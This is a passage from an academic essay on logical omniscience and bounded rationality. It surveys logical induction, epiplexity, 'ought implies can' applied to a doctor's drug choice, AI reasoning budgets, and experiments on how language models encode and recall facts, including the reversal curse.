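where S means that it is sunny and W that it is windy. The first part is true exactly when it is sunny and the last exactly when it is windy, while the middle part denies that it is both. The sentence is therefore a contradiction. Watson doesn't see this at first. He attends to one part at a time, and each time his probabilities in every row take in what he has just noticed. By the end they all give the sentence probability 0, and he declines.

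Elga and Rayo treat the decision to think as a choice like any other. Suppose Watson initially gives the sentence a probability of 0.5 and expects a minute's thought to settle whether it is true. Betting at once has an expected value of 0.5 × £100 − £5 = £45. Thinking first has an expected value of 0.5 × £95 + 0.5 × £0 = £47.50, so it is worth up to £2.50 of effort. No other theory discussed here explains so directly why a reasonable person stops to work something out. But the theory invites a regress, since deciding whether to think also takes thought, and Elga and Rayo grant that at some point a person must simply choose.

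Another problem is that we can't read a person's beliefs off any one row. The stuck solver plainly believes that "dreamt" is a word, though her current row gives this a low probability, so Elga and Rayo look instead at how the whole table disposes her to behave. It is also unclear how finely to divide the situations. With too many rows, the table becomes a list of a person's habits and explains nothing. And their simple model of what is obvious can still require too much. In an example they credit to Dogramaci, someone attending to the chance of drawing an ace (4/52) and the chance of drawing a heart (13/52) must immediately give "ace or heart" a probability of 16/52, although many sensible people would need a moment to subtract the ace of hearts.

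Kelly is a problem for the theory here too. If she never attends to the sentences about the cub and the danger together, her table need not have a row that connects them. Under the theory, her only possible mistake is choosing not to think about it, and that is a mistake only if her probabilities at the time made thinking seem worthwhile. A walker frightened by the cub probably meets that condition, but one happily absorbed in photographing it may not.

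### What would settle the dispute

Defenders of omniscience would have to show that their ideal helps to evaluate agents who cannot meet it. They could do this by using the ideal to derive the probabilities that Watson should work with when the note is unreliable or hard to reach. They also need a convincing account of the drugged coffee, because it would be strange for an ideal of rationality to require an infallible reasoner to ignore good evidence about herself.

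Their opponents would have to state a rule under which Kelly is at fault and the complexity theorist is not, and then answer Carr by explaining why the line belongs there. Dogramaci comes closest, by drawing the line at what a person is in a position to know. But that depends on an undefined notion of a simple step, and what is simple for a logician may be impossible for a beginner. The opponents also need to explain how confident the theorist should have been in October. A credence of 0.95 seems reasonable and 0.01 does not, even though she had no proof either way, and none of the rules above explains the difference. Mathematical theories of logical uncertainty, such as logical induction, are attempts to provide such an explanation.

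The two sides disagree less about decisions than they seem to. Smithies agrees that a person with a carefully checked proof shouldn't bet her house on it, and his opponents can agree that if the proof is correct, the theorem can't be false. Jill's notes may therefore support the claim that C is the cure as strongly as anything could, while the probability she should use in choosing a drug remains well below 1.

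## Mathematical models of what a limited reasoner can learn from its data

Mathematicians and computer scientists have also studied reasoners who are not logically omniscient. They set an explicit limit on how much a reasoner can compute, which lets them prove what it can and cannot do.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses two characters to contrast unlimited and limited reasoners. Alexei plays a video game that he can hold entirely in his mind. He may not know which game it is, but for any given game he knows what every sequence of button presses would do. Emmy is part of the world she reasons about and much smaller than it, so she cannot store a detailed description of even one way the world might be. Jill is more like Emmy. Researchers call her kind of doubt logical uncertainty, or uncertainty about what follows from information one already has.

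### Knowing what an algorithm can confirm

In the standard logic of knowledge, an agent knows a claim if it is true in every possible world she has not ruled out. Anything that follows from Jill's notes is true in all the worlds where the notes are true, so she automatically knows it. In 1994 Joseph Halpern and two co-authors proposed a different definition, called algorithmic knowledge. The agent has an algorithm that takes a claim and the agent's current state and returns "Yes", "No" or "?". The agent knows the claim if and only if the algorithm returns "Yes".

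This resembles knowledge only if the algorithm is reliable. In *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, Halpern and Pucella call an algorithm sound if it returns "Yes" only for claims the agent knows in the standard sense, and "No" only for claims she does not. A sound algorithm can return "?" for any claim.

One of their examples comes from computer security. An eavesdropper can split intercepted messages into parts and decrypt any part for which she has the key, but cannot break the encryption. Suppose she intercepts an encrypted message on Monday and its key on Tuesday. Her algorithm searches for a way to extract the text using only these operations. It fails on Monday and succeeds on Tuesday, so she does not have the text until Tuesday. Similarly, if Jill has a minute and her algorithm would need a week, it returns "?" and she does not know that C is the cure. With the same notes and a fast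 enough computer, she would know.

The definition works well for Jill, but it depends entirely on the choice of algorithm. Halpern and Pucella point out that whoever builds the model must explain where the algorithm comes from. This can be awkward because Alice need not be running any particular test when she does not know whether a large number is prime, yet under the definition we must read "Alice knows that it is prime" as "Alice knows it by this test".

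The definition also sets no standard for good reasoning. For any finite list of claims, there is a model in which the agent knows exactly those claims. The definition describes Kelly, who failed to connect the grizzly cub with her own danger, only as having an algorithm that returns "?". This answer also doesn't record degrees of confidence, so the complexity theorist who was 95 percent confident of VP ≠ VNP in October gets the same "?" for that theorem as for a claim she has no reason to believe.

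### Credences as market prices

The statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem of logical uncertainty by 1950. He later used chess to show how probabilities can change through thought alone. The rules and the position determine whether a move wins, but a player's probability that it wins goes up and down as she analyses the position.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a standard for such changes. It treats a reasoner's credences as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical claim is worth $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents represents a credence of 0.75. Prices can change every day, while a slow process of proof produces more and more theorems.

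A trader is a strategy for buying and selling shares in response to prices. It is efficiently computable if the time it takes to choose its trades on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. A trader exploits the market if it has unlimited possible profits but limited possible losses. For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader can never be down more than $4.50, but it is up $500 after 1,000 days and its profit keeps growing.

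A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can run such a market. Their program combines the efficient traders into one large firm, adding more of them each day and limiting each one's budget. It then sets prices at which the firm can make almost no profit. Such prices always exist because traders have to respond smoothly to price changes. If a trader buys at a low price and sells at a high one, there is a price in between at which it does neither.

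Hacking's bookmaker missed the same mistakes as the customer. The market improves on this because it includes every efficient strategy, even those nobody has thought of.

### Ten percent for an unknown digit

Consider a list of digits of π whose positions grow so fast that nobody can compute the *n*th digit on the list by day *n*. Suppose that a tenth of these digits are 7s and that no efficient method can predict which ones. On day *n*, what probability should a reasoner assign to the claim that the *n*th digit on the list is a 7?

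If such claims kept selling at 15 cents, a trader could sell one share in each of 1,000 claims for $150 and owe about $100, because about 100 of the claims would be true. If they kept selling at 5 cents, it could buy 1,000 shares for $50 and collect about $100. A trader that kept its bets small and waited for proofs to settle them could exploit the market by repeating either strategy forever. Only a price near 10 cents prevents this. The same reasoning applies to the other nine values, so each gets a credence of about 10 percent. If a fast method could predict the digits, some trader would use it, and the prices would have to move towards $0 or $1.

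The 10 percent is the limit, as *n* grows, of the price of the *n*th claim on day *n*. Each claim's price later approaches $1 or $0, once a proof settles whether its digit is a 7. The theorem puts no bound on how large *n* must be before the day-*n* price is close to 10 cents. Correction can be extremely slow, because a trader has to wait for proofs before it can be sure of its profits, and proofs about distant digits take a very long time.

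There is also no general way to compute how long to wait for a provable claim's price to approach $1. Suppose we could compute, for every claim and every margin, a day by which the price would be within that margin of $1 if the claim were provable. We could then test any claim by searching for a proof while watching its price. If the claim were provable, the search would eventually find a proof. If it were unprovable, its price would settle below $1 and eventually miss one of these deadlines. We could therefore decide, for every claim, whether it is provable, but no method can do this.

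Logical inductors can learn patterns long before proofs confirm them. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but takes much longer to run on each new input. As *n* grows, the inductor's price on day *n* for the claim that the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input *n* approaches $1, even if running the program on that input would take centuries.

The theory therefore gives some support to the complexity theorist, who could rely on patterns among similar conjectures. But it doesn't require her credence of 0.95. A trader can make only a limited profit from one bad price, so a logical inductor could have priced VP ≠ VNP at 1 cent in October. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical, and it has no procedure for choosing which questions to work on.

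### Why one question is not enough

*Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (MacFie, 2017) treats the quality of a credence as dependent on the computing power available to produce it. Quality can be measured by a penalty equal to the squared difference between the credence and the claim's truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose a tenth of the digits in a sequence are 7s and nobody can tell which. If each digit is given the same credence *x* of being a 7, the average penalty is 0.1(1 − *x*)² + 0.9*x*². This is lowest at *x* = 0.1, where it equals 0.09, compared with 0.25 at *x* = 0.5.

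This only works for a whole class of questions. For a yes-or-no question about a single digit, one fast program prints "yes" and another prints "no". One of them is right, so the best fast program for that question gives the true answer, even if nobody knows which program it is. MacFie concludes that we have to assess credences over many questions at once.

But a question can belong to many classes. VP ≠ VNP, for example, is a famous conjecture, a claim about the limits of algorithms, and a claim that most experts believed. The proportion of claims that turn out to be true may differ between these classes. If so, the recommended credence depends on which class we choose. MacFie recognises this as one source of subjectivity.

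### Structure and randomness

Logical induction concerns credences in mathematical claims. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) models how much a limited observer can learn from a body of data, such as a long string of 0s and 1s.

The model relies on the link between probability and compression. A good code uses short descriptions for likely data and long ones for unlikely data. If a program assigns probability *p* to a string, the best code based on that program describes the string in about log₂(1/*p*) bits. A string with probability 1/8, for example, takes 3 bits.

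Now choose a time limit *T*. Consider every program that can assign probabilities to possible data *X*, and draw samples from them, within that limit. The best program *P*\* is the one that minimises

|*P*| + E[log₂ 1/*P*(*X*)],

where |*P*| is the length of the program in bits and E is an average over the possible data. The two parts of this minimum have separate names:

- **Epiplexity** is |*P*\*|, the length of the best program. It measures the structure that the observer can learn.
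- **Time-bounded entropy** is E[log₂ 1/*P*\*(*X*)], the average number of bits still needed to describe the data. It measures what remains random to that observer.

If adding a rule to the program takes 500 bits and shortens the description of the data by 2,000, the best program includes the rule, and the rule counts as structure. If the rule would shorten the description by only 300 bits, the best program leaves it out. A string that repeats 01 has little time-bounded entropy and little epiplexity. A long series of fair coin tosses has high time-bounded entropy but almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can give every sequence the same probability.

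Nobody can search through every program, so Finzi and colleagues estimate these quantities by training neural networks. One estimate of epiplexity compares the bits needed to encode each piece of training data when the network first processes it with the bits needed once training is finished, and adds up the differences. They acknowledge that this estimate is not rigorous, and they also use a slower, more exact method. Both methods measure what a particular kind of network learned, and a better program might learn more from the same data.

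One experiment trained language models on simple rules that update a row of 64 cells, each of which is on or off. A cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours. The models had to predict the row that results from applying a rule 48 times to a starting row. With rule 15, they quickly learned to do this and had little left to learn. With rule 30, they made no progress, so the final rows were effectively random for them. With rule 54, they kept improving with more computing power, which indicates a lot of learnable structure. The three rules are almost equally simple and take the same amount of computing to run.

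### A million bits from a 256-bit seed

A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random string, called a seed, into a much longer one that no efficient test can distinguish from random. Much of modern cryptography depends on the conjecture that such generators exist.

Suppose a generator turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits, and describing the generator takes 2,000 bits. An observer with unlimited computing power could try every seed. There are 2²⁵⁶ seeds, so there are at most 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs, and identifying one takes at most 256 bits. For this observer, the million bits contain at most about 2,256 bits of information, 256 to identify the output and 2,000 to describe the generator.

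A limited observer can't find the seed by trying them all. There are about 10⁷⁷ seeds, and a computer that tested 10¹⁸ per second would need more than 10⁵¹ years. Finzi and colleagues prove that the time-bounded entropy is greater than *n* − 2 − *nε*, where *n* is the length of the output and *ε* is the largest advantage an efficient test has in distinguishing it from random bits. For a million-bit output and an *ε* of one in a trillion, that is about 999,998 bits. The epiplexity is close to a small constant, so to this observer the output looks like a million random bits with almost nothing to learn. The theorem is about what happens as seeds get longer, so the figures for a single 256-bit seed are only an illustration.

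If someone gives the limited observer the seed and the generator, she can produce the whole string. Learning 256 bits then removes a million bits of uncertainty. This is impossible in ordinary information theory, because a message can't remove more bits of uncertainty than it contains.

### Whether calculation adds information

The generator is deterministic once it has its seed, and in ordinary information theory a deterministic process cannot create information. For a limited observer it can, since the generator turns 256 unpredictable bits into about a million. According to Finzi and colleagues, the increase is small if a short, fast program can reverse the process. The generator produces a large increase because recovering the seed from the output is infeasible.

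The generator adds only noise, but computing can also add structure. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, started with the rules and a short learning procedure. After a great deal of computing, it had megabytes of learned parameters and played better than any human. An observer with unlimited computing power could work out all of this from the rules and the procedure, but a limited observer can learn a lot from the result.

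Defenders of logical omniscience hold that calculation only reveals what the evidence already supported. Suppose there are 1,000 pages of notes like Jill's. Each page entails which of two equally likely drugs is the cure, but the derivation takes a week, and no quicker method does better than chance. If someone writes the right answer at the bottom of each page, a reader with unlimited computation gains no information, but a reader with an hour per page gains about 1,000 bits, as much as she would from 1,000 informative observations.

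A defender could reply that this measures what a reader can get out of the notes, not what the notes support. A locked safe contains the same documents whether or not anyone has the combination. This is fair, and no theorem about compression can settle how we should use the word "evidence". But the reply also implies that the amount of support in the notes doesn't show how much the hurried reader can learn from them, or how much seeing the answers would help her.

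Limited reasoners also have trouble with the standard rules for conditional probability. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from their product is, as far as is publicly known, much harder. In ordinary information theory, the total information is the same whether we learn the primes or the product first. Finzi and colleagues prove that the order matters to a limited observer if certain functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. They also prove that an efficient probability model that fits such a function in the easy direction cannot obey Bayes' theorem.

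A related effect appeared with records of chess games. Language models that received the final position before the moves predicted the data less accurately, but learned more structure from it, than models that received the moves first. The difference disappeared when the models had little computing power.

*On the Computability of Conditional Probability* (2010) proves that a computer can sometimes calculate the probabilities of combinations of events even though no program can calculate the conditional probabilities that follow from them. There is therefore no general algorithm for updating on evidence, even with unlimited time.

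### Which limit to use

All these models need a limit on computing, and none of them determines what it should be. One response is to use the same limit for everybody. *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* (Lopez-Wild) sets the limit at what some computer program could do with unlimited time and memory. If no program could satisfy a norm, the norm does not apply to real agents. Lopez-Wild uses this test to argue that credences must add up properly over infinitely many possibilities. Without that requirement, someone could give every ticket in an infinite lottery probability 0 and still be certain that one of them will win, but no program could compute such credences.

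This avoids Carr's complaint that such limits depend on convention or context. But it is far too permissive in Jill's case, because her week-long calculation and the search through 10⁷⁷ seeds are both computable. David Thorstad, whom Lopez-Wild also discusses, proposes basing the limits on fixed features of an agent's cognitive architecture, such as its working memory capacity. That is more realistic, but it makes rationality vary with the agent's abilities.

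Polynomial time, the limit used in many of the theorems, does not settle individual cases either. It restricts how fast computing time grows as problems get larger, so it doesn't determine whether Jill has a minute or a week. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a stricter definition of "efficient" would produce a less capable reasoner that runs faster.

An exact time limit does not determine which methods the agent knows. Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy depend on the best program that runs within the limit, whether or not anyone has found it. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said these weaknesses had always existed. Although the mathematics had not changed, anyone who knew the new methods could now feasibly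 do more.

A discovery of this kind does not change time-bounded entropy, because the faster program was always possible. Algorithmic knowledge depends on the algorithm the agent has, so it can change when she learns a new method. It is closer to what matters when someone has to act, but using it as the standard would excuse Kelly, whose algorithm missed an obvious step. A reasonable standard would lie somewhere between the best possible method and the one the agent uses, but none of these models specifies it.

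The natural time limit for Jill is the time she has before she must treat John. But a time limit does not solve the problem Naoko faced with her two test results. If Jill has an hour and two sets of notes that each take an hour to work through, she can finish either set but not both. She has to decide which set is worth working through before she knows what either would show.

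## Whether an agent ought to act on what only a long calculation would show

Jill's notes entail that C is the cure, but she can't work this out before she has to treat John. Many philosophers accept that "ought" implies "can", so that nobody has an obligation to do what she is unable to do. Jill can give C as easily as A, so this principle doesn't clearly free her from an obligation to give it. But she can't identify C as the cure in time, and philosophers disagree about whether that kind of inability affects what she ought to do.

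### Beating Karpov at chess

*The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism* (Howard-Snyder 1997) argues against objective consequentialism, the view that an agent ought to do whatever will in fact have the best consequences. Howard-Snyder argues that she can make each of many series of chess moves, at least one of which would beat the former world champion Anatoly Karpov, but that she can't beat Karpov. She would therefore have no obligation to win, even if something important depended on it. Finding the act with the best consequences is usually at least as hard as finding the winning moves, so on her argument people usually can't produce the best consequences and have no obligation to.

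The argument depends on what counts as being able to do something. Howard-Snyder's test is whether choosing to do it would make success very likely. By this test, Pete Sampras can ace most tennis players even though he sometimes misses, but a weak chess player can't beat Karpov, because choosing to win would almost certainly fail. A critic might say that a weak player who wins by luck was able to win. Howard-Snyder answers that objective consequentialism would then have about a one in a billion chance of being true.

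Erik Carlson compares the task to opening a safe without knowing the combination. A person can dial any ten-digit number, including the right one, but she lacks a fact that no amount of thought will give her. In chess, she can see the rules and the position. Which moves would win may still depend on how Karpov would reply, which is a fact about him. But suppose the game has reached a position from which she could force a win whatever he did. The winning moves then follow from what she can see, and she lacks only the calculation.

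This version is a problem for perspectivists as well as objectivists. On ordinary probability theory, the rules and the position make it certain that those moves would win, so the evidence-relative ought favours them too. Howard-Snyder accepts that her objection may also apply to subjective consequentialism, which judges acts by what the agent knows, believes or could find out. Qizilbash (1999), in a comment also titled *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism*, argues that "ought implies can" raises a problem for a reformulated version of that view.

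### Whether she can win after all

Carlson (1999), in *The Oughts and Cans of Objective Consequentialism*, doubts that people are usually unable to produce the best consequences. A chess player can make the moves that would beat Karpov, so in one sense she can beat him. But this sense of "can" is very weak. In Eric Wiland's example, almost anyone "can" write an article explaining how to cure AIDS, since the article is only a sequence of letters. Anyone who really could write it would surely be obligated to. *Monkeys, Typewriters, and Objective Consequentialism* argues that objective consequentialism implies that we almost never act rightly, because some other available act would almost certainly have better consequences.

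Carlson's other reply is more successful. Objective consequentialism picks out a particular series of moves, perhaps beginning with the king's pawn, and the player can make those moves. It need not include the instruction to "beat Karpov" or "produce the best consequences". Howard-Snyder objects that this turns the theory into a huge list of unrelated instructions. Vuko Andrić, who agrees with her that the player can't beat Karpov, answers that the general principle explains why each act on the list is obligatory. It is not a further instruction that the player must be able to follow.

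Andrić's answer makes objectivism consistent with "ought implies can", but it leaves the player with an obligation that she could meet only by luck. Schwarz (2020), in *Ability and possibility*, offers a reason to reject such obligations. A person can open the safe "effectively" if some available choice would open it, and "transparently" only if she also knows which choice that is. Schwarz argues that obligation requires transparent ability, because judgements about what people ought to do are supposed to guide or advise them.

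On this test, Jill has no obligation to cure John completely, since she doesn't know which drug would do it. But she knows how to give C, so the test doesn't rule out an obligation to give it. Hicks, in *Non-Ideal Prescriptions for the Morally Uncertain*, rules out such an obligation by requiring that an agent be able to act in response to the reasons that favour the act. In Hicks's variant of Jackson's case, a careful doctor could give the risky drug only if she formed a groundless belief that it was the cure, or stopped caring about risk or evidence. None of these changes would be a response to reasons, so she has no obligation to give the drug. The same is true of Jill, and this explains her case better than the claim that she is unable to give C.

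### Expected value is hard to calculate too

Many consequentialists have hoped to make their theory usable by replacing actual results with expected ones. Fred Feldman (2006), in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*, argues that this makes the theory even harder to use. (Richard Feldman, who limits evidence to what a person has in mind, is a different philosopher.) Before Jill could calculate anything, she would have to list all her options and every possible outcome of each, with its value and probability.

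Fred Feldman found at least 24,000 prescription drugs available in the United States. Jill, who must choose a treatment for her patient, could prescribe any of them, and pairs would give her about 288 million more options. Each option has thousands of possible outcomes, because Feldman counts each complete way the world might turn out as one outcome. Her patient would die long before she worked through them all. Jill's evidence may support a definite probability for each outcome, but she cannot tell what it is. If the probabilities are supposed to be her own opinions instead, she has no opinion about most of the outcomes.

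J. J. C. Smart gave the usual answer, that rough estimates are good enough. Fred Feldman replies that objectivists can say the same about actual results. But in Jackson's case even a rough estimate of expected value favours A, while a guess at which option would have the best result would rule A out. Expected value can therefore guide Jill in simple cases without exact numbers. Feldman's argument does show that when there are many options, or the evidence is hard to process, the evidence-relative ought can be as hard to discover as the objective one.

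The difficulty of a calculation also depends on who does it. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) considers a version of the Golden Rule that tests each act against everyone else's preferences. With two possible acts, five preferences per person and eight billion people, the test takes 80 billion steps, even for an agent who already knows how each act affects each preference. A person doing one step a second would need about 2,500 years, while a computer doing a billion a second would need 80 seconds.

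### Calculating as something Jill can do

Calculating is itself an act with costs and benefits. Suppose Jill has time for a shortened version of her calculation, which would cost 5 points in delay and identify the cure with reliability *r*. If she does it and acts on the result, the expected value is

100*r* − 1000(1 − *r*) − 5.

This is higher than the 80 points for drug A only if *r* is above about 0.986. Calculating is worth 84 points with a reliability of 0.99, but only 40 with 0.95. At an *r* of 0.985, she ought to act on the result if someone gives it to her, but she ought not to give up 5 points to get it.

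A better procedure can make an unreliable method worth using. Suppose *r* is 0.95 and Jill can do the calculation in two ways, with independent errors, for 10 points in total. She will give whichever drug both calculations favour, or A if they disagree. Both are right with probability 0.9025 and both wrong with probability 0.0025, and they disagree with probability 0.095. The expected value is

0.9025 × 100 − 0.0025 × 1000 + 0.095 × 80 − 10 = 85.35.

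So calculating twice is better than giving A at once, although calculating once and acting on the result is much worse.

These sums treat the result of the calculation as uncertain, which a logically omniscient agent could not do. Schwarz, in *Is it ever rational to calculate expected utilities?*, shows that such an agent should never pay to calculate. Suppose she can go left, go right, or calculate which has the higher expected value and then do that. If calculating costs *c*, and its result is independent of the unknown facts about the world, its expected value is

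*q* × EU(left) + (1 − *q*) × EU(right) − *c*,

where EU is expected value and *q* is the probability that the calculation favours going left. The first two terms are an average, which can't be greater than the larger of EU(left) and EU(right). Taking the better option immediately is therefore always better than calculating first. An omniscient agent who knows her own probabilities and values already knows which option that is.

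Schwarz concludes that we need a model of agents with limited rationality before we can say when they ought to calculate. Jill's *r* belongs in such a model. She can estimate it from how often similar calculations have gone right, without knowing the result of this one.

### Deciding how to decide

Estimating *r* and comparing the options also take thought, which invites the same regress as Elga and Rayo's theory. *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad 2022) illustrates the regress with someone deciding how much to save for retirement. She can choose an amount, a method for choosing an amount, a method for choosing that method, and so on without end. Some theorists study the limit of the whole series, but that looks very unlike any problem a limited agent faces.

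On another approach, which goes back to the economist Herbert Simon, behaviour is rational if it results from appropriate deliberation. Thorstad objects with a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many intelligent people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, although it costs 5. Their decision not to check may have been reasonable, because checking every quick answer would take too much effort. If each step is judged by the thinking behind it, the quick reasoning and the answer would then be rational too. Thorstad thinks both are irrational and only the decision not to check was sound.

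Thorstad objects to stopping the regress by settling for a decision that is good enough, because stopping early doesn't guarantee such a decision and setting the standard for "good enough" can itself take deliberation. He instead assesses each level separately, so that an act, a method, or a choice of method is rational if it is the best one available. An agent faces only the levels at which she can really make a choice, which may be just the first few. If thinking about methods for choosing methods isn't worth the time and effort, the rational course at that level is to do nothing, whether or not she has worked this out first.

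In Jill's case, not much is at stake beyond the first few levels. Even a perfectly reliable calculation would earn her 95 points, only 15 more than A would. If she would otherwise give A, thinking about whether to calculate can't be worth more than 15 points.

Assessing the levels separately does not settle whether Jill acts rightly when she sensibly decides not to calculate and gives A. If we assess the act by what her notes strictly imply, she deliberated well and then did the wrong thing. If we assess it by the probabilities she could reasonably work with, she did the right thing at both levels.

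### Removing, excusing or replacing the duty

Jill's limits may remove her duty to give C, excuse her for breaching it, or leave her with a duty to use the best procedure she can.

Vranas (2007), in *I Ought, Therefore I Can*, defends the principle that an agent has an obligation at a given time only if she then has the ability and opportunity to fulfil it. This principle underlies the claim that limits remove duties. Combined with Hicks's account of ability, it removes Jill's duty to give C. But it doesn't determine what she should do instead, and it doesn't rule out tossing a coin between B and C.

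Those who think Jill merely has an excuse can keep the simple claim that she ought to give the drug that will cure John, or the drug that her notes support. They then need to say when she deserves blame, and two of Fred Feldman's examples suggest that this depends on how an agent decides. A doctor who has been drinking keeps making mistakes in his sums, gives up and hands over the first bottle he finds, which happens to have the highest expected value. Another doctor checks his sums twice, but solar radiation has disturbed his calculator and he prescribes the treatment with the lower expected value. The drunk doctor deserves blame and the careful one doesn't, although only the drunk doctor chose the option his evidence favoured.

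A duty to use the best feasible procedure fits both examples and also implies that Jill ought to calculate twice, give the drug that both calculations favour, and give A if they disagree. About once in 400 such cases, both calculations will be wrong and following the procedure will kill the patient. That is a serious risk, but the procedure is still her best option when she has to choose.

The best procedure isn't always the most thorough. In an example from *The zetetic turn and the procedural turn*, Gertrude has 17 hours of shop video and finds extremely convincing evidence of theft in the first hour, but watches the other 16 anyway. Her conclusion is well supported, but she has wasted her time. "Best" must also mean best among the procedures Jill knows or could find with reasonable effort. Otherwise, finding the right procedure might be harder than the original calculation.

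Bradley (2024), in *Ought-Implies-Can in Context*, suggests that part of the disagreement is about words. At 8:57, a student who went to the cinema instead of writing his paper asks what he should do about the 9:00 deadline. "You should hand in your paper by nine" can be true as a statement of the ideal, or as a way of blaming him, but it is useless as advice. "Jill ought to give C" may likewise be true as a statement of the ideal, but Jill is asking for advice, and the best advice is to follow the procedure.

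### Reasoning budgets

For AI models, the limit is often a reasoning budget, like the token cap that kept the contract checker from finding the cancelled guarantee. Suppose a model that advises a hospital's doctors needs 40,000 tokens to derive the cure from Jill's notes, but the hospital has capped it at 10,000. Does the model count as unable to find the cure if the hospital could raise the cap?

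If the model can't change the cap or ask for more, the cap affects its choice as a deadline would. The model has no duty to name the cure, but it ought to use its 10,000 tokens well, report that it did not finish, and recommend A. The cap would not excuse presenting a guess as a finished result, or stopping after 2,000 tokens if the model could have continued and the extra reasoning was worth doing.

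The hospital's position is closer to that of the student who went to the cinema. Bradley holds that people can deserve blame for not doing what they can't do if they are to blame for the inability, and Howard-Snyder also denies that inability excuses when it results from the agent's own failures. But setting a cap is not always a failure. Suppose the delay and expense of a larger budget would reduce the benefit by 5 points per patient. If the larger budget made the model's answers 99 percent reliable, acting on them would bring 84 points per patient, and the hospital would lose 4 of those points by keeping the cap and having its doctors give A. If the answers were only 98 percent reliable, acting on them would bring 73 points, and the hospital would be right to keep the cap. Some patients would then miss a complete cure that a longer calculation would have found, but no one would have done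 wrong.

The student created the inability that limits them, whereas the model works within a token budget that the hospital set. That limit can therefore remove a duty from the model without removing one from the hospital. If the hospital knew that doctors would ask about lethal drugs but set a budget suited to booking appointments, it can't defend a bad recommendation by saying that the model ran out of tokens.

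## Whether knowledge stored in a model's weights counts as its evidence

In the first version of Jill's case, the deciding trial report is in her memory but does not come to mind. Similarly, a language model's weights may let it reproduce a fact in one setting, but it gives a wrong answer when a user asks about the same fact in another. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show how often this happens in particular models, and they let us say more exactly what it means for a model to "have" a fact.

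### Encoding and recall

A model that answers wrongly may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored it but failed to produce it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, designed a test to tell these failures apart. They asked 13 models from OpenAI and Google ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Each model answered every question eight times with thinking (text a model writes for itself before it answers) and eight times without. Another model graded the roughly 4.5 million responses.

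One example is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A direct question asks for whatever the source text mentions later, here the club, while a reverse question gives the club and asks for the band. A model passes a question if more than half of its gradable answers are right.

- A model **encodes** a fact if it passes at least one of two tests that resemble its training. It either continues the Wikipedia passage from just before the missing item, or reads that passage with a question in place of the last sentence.
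- A model **recalls** a fact if it passes all four ordinary questions, two direct and two reverse, without the passage.

Calderon and colleagues say that a model "knows" a fact it recalls, but the word "recalls" leaves open whether models know anything. The other four questions are multiple choice and test whether the model recognises the answer.

The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall 25 to 33 percent. Smaller models encoded much less. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the model with 1 billion parameters encoded 15 percent of the facts, and the model with 27 billion encoded 77 percent.

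Part of the gap between encoding and recall comes from the definitions. Suppose a model had a 90 percent chance of passing each question, whatever its form, independently of the others. It would encode 99 percent of the facts, because encoding requires passing at least one of two questions, but recall only 66 percent, because recall requires passing all four. The exact size of the gap therefore means little. But a model fails a question only if at least half of its graded answers are wrong, so these models can clearly supply many facts in a familiar passage that they cannot reliably give when a user asks.

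The failures were more common for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5 percent of the facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5 percent of those from the least visited. Of the facts it encoded, it recalled 84.6 percent of those from the popular pages and 63.3 percent of those from the obscure ones. As *LUMOS* (2026) points out, studies of what models know rarely check what the models were trained on. Calderon and colleagues reasonably assume that developers train on Wikipedia.

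### The reversal curse

Models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often cannot produce A when given B, a failure known as the reversal curse. In an experiment by Calderon and colleagues, GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent of its encoded facts when the questions were direct and 74 percent when they were reversed. In multiple choice, however, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models, and easier for nine. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models store the association in both directions and that the errors come from failing to retrieve it.

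The multiple-choice result has a simpler explanation. Given the names of four bands, a model could use the association it learned from each band to its club. It would then recognise Oasis without any stored link from the club to the band. This would fit *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026), whose measurements of models' internals are consistent with the two directions being stored separately, even in models trained to answer both ways. The weakness isn't inherent to the technology, since *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) changed the training data for a model with 1 billion parameters and raised its success on reversal tasks from near zero to 50 percent.

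On either explanation, whether a model can use a fact depends on the question, much as Elga and Rayo's puzzle solver knew the word "dreamt" but could not find it. This is awkward for accounts that treat evidence as a list of propositions, because a model may be able to use the single proposition "Oasis first played at the Boardwalk" to answer one question but not the other.

### What thinking recovers

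In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had encoded but failed to recall without thinking, and only 5 to 20 percent of the facts they had not encoded. This suggests that thinking mostly helps models retrieve what they have stored. Even with thinking, the strongest models failed on 11 to 12 percent of all facts.

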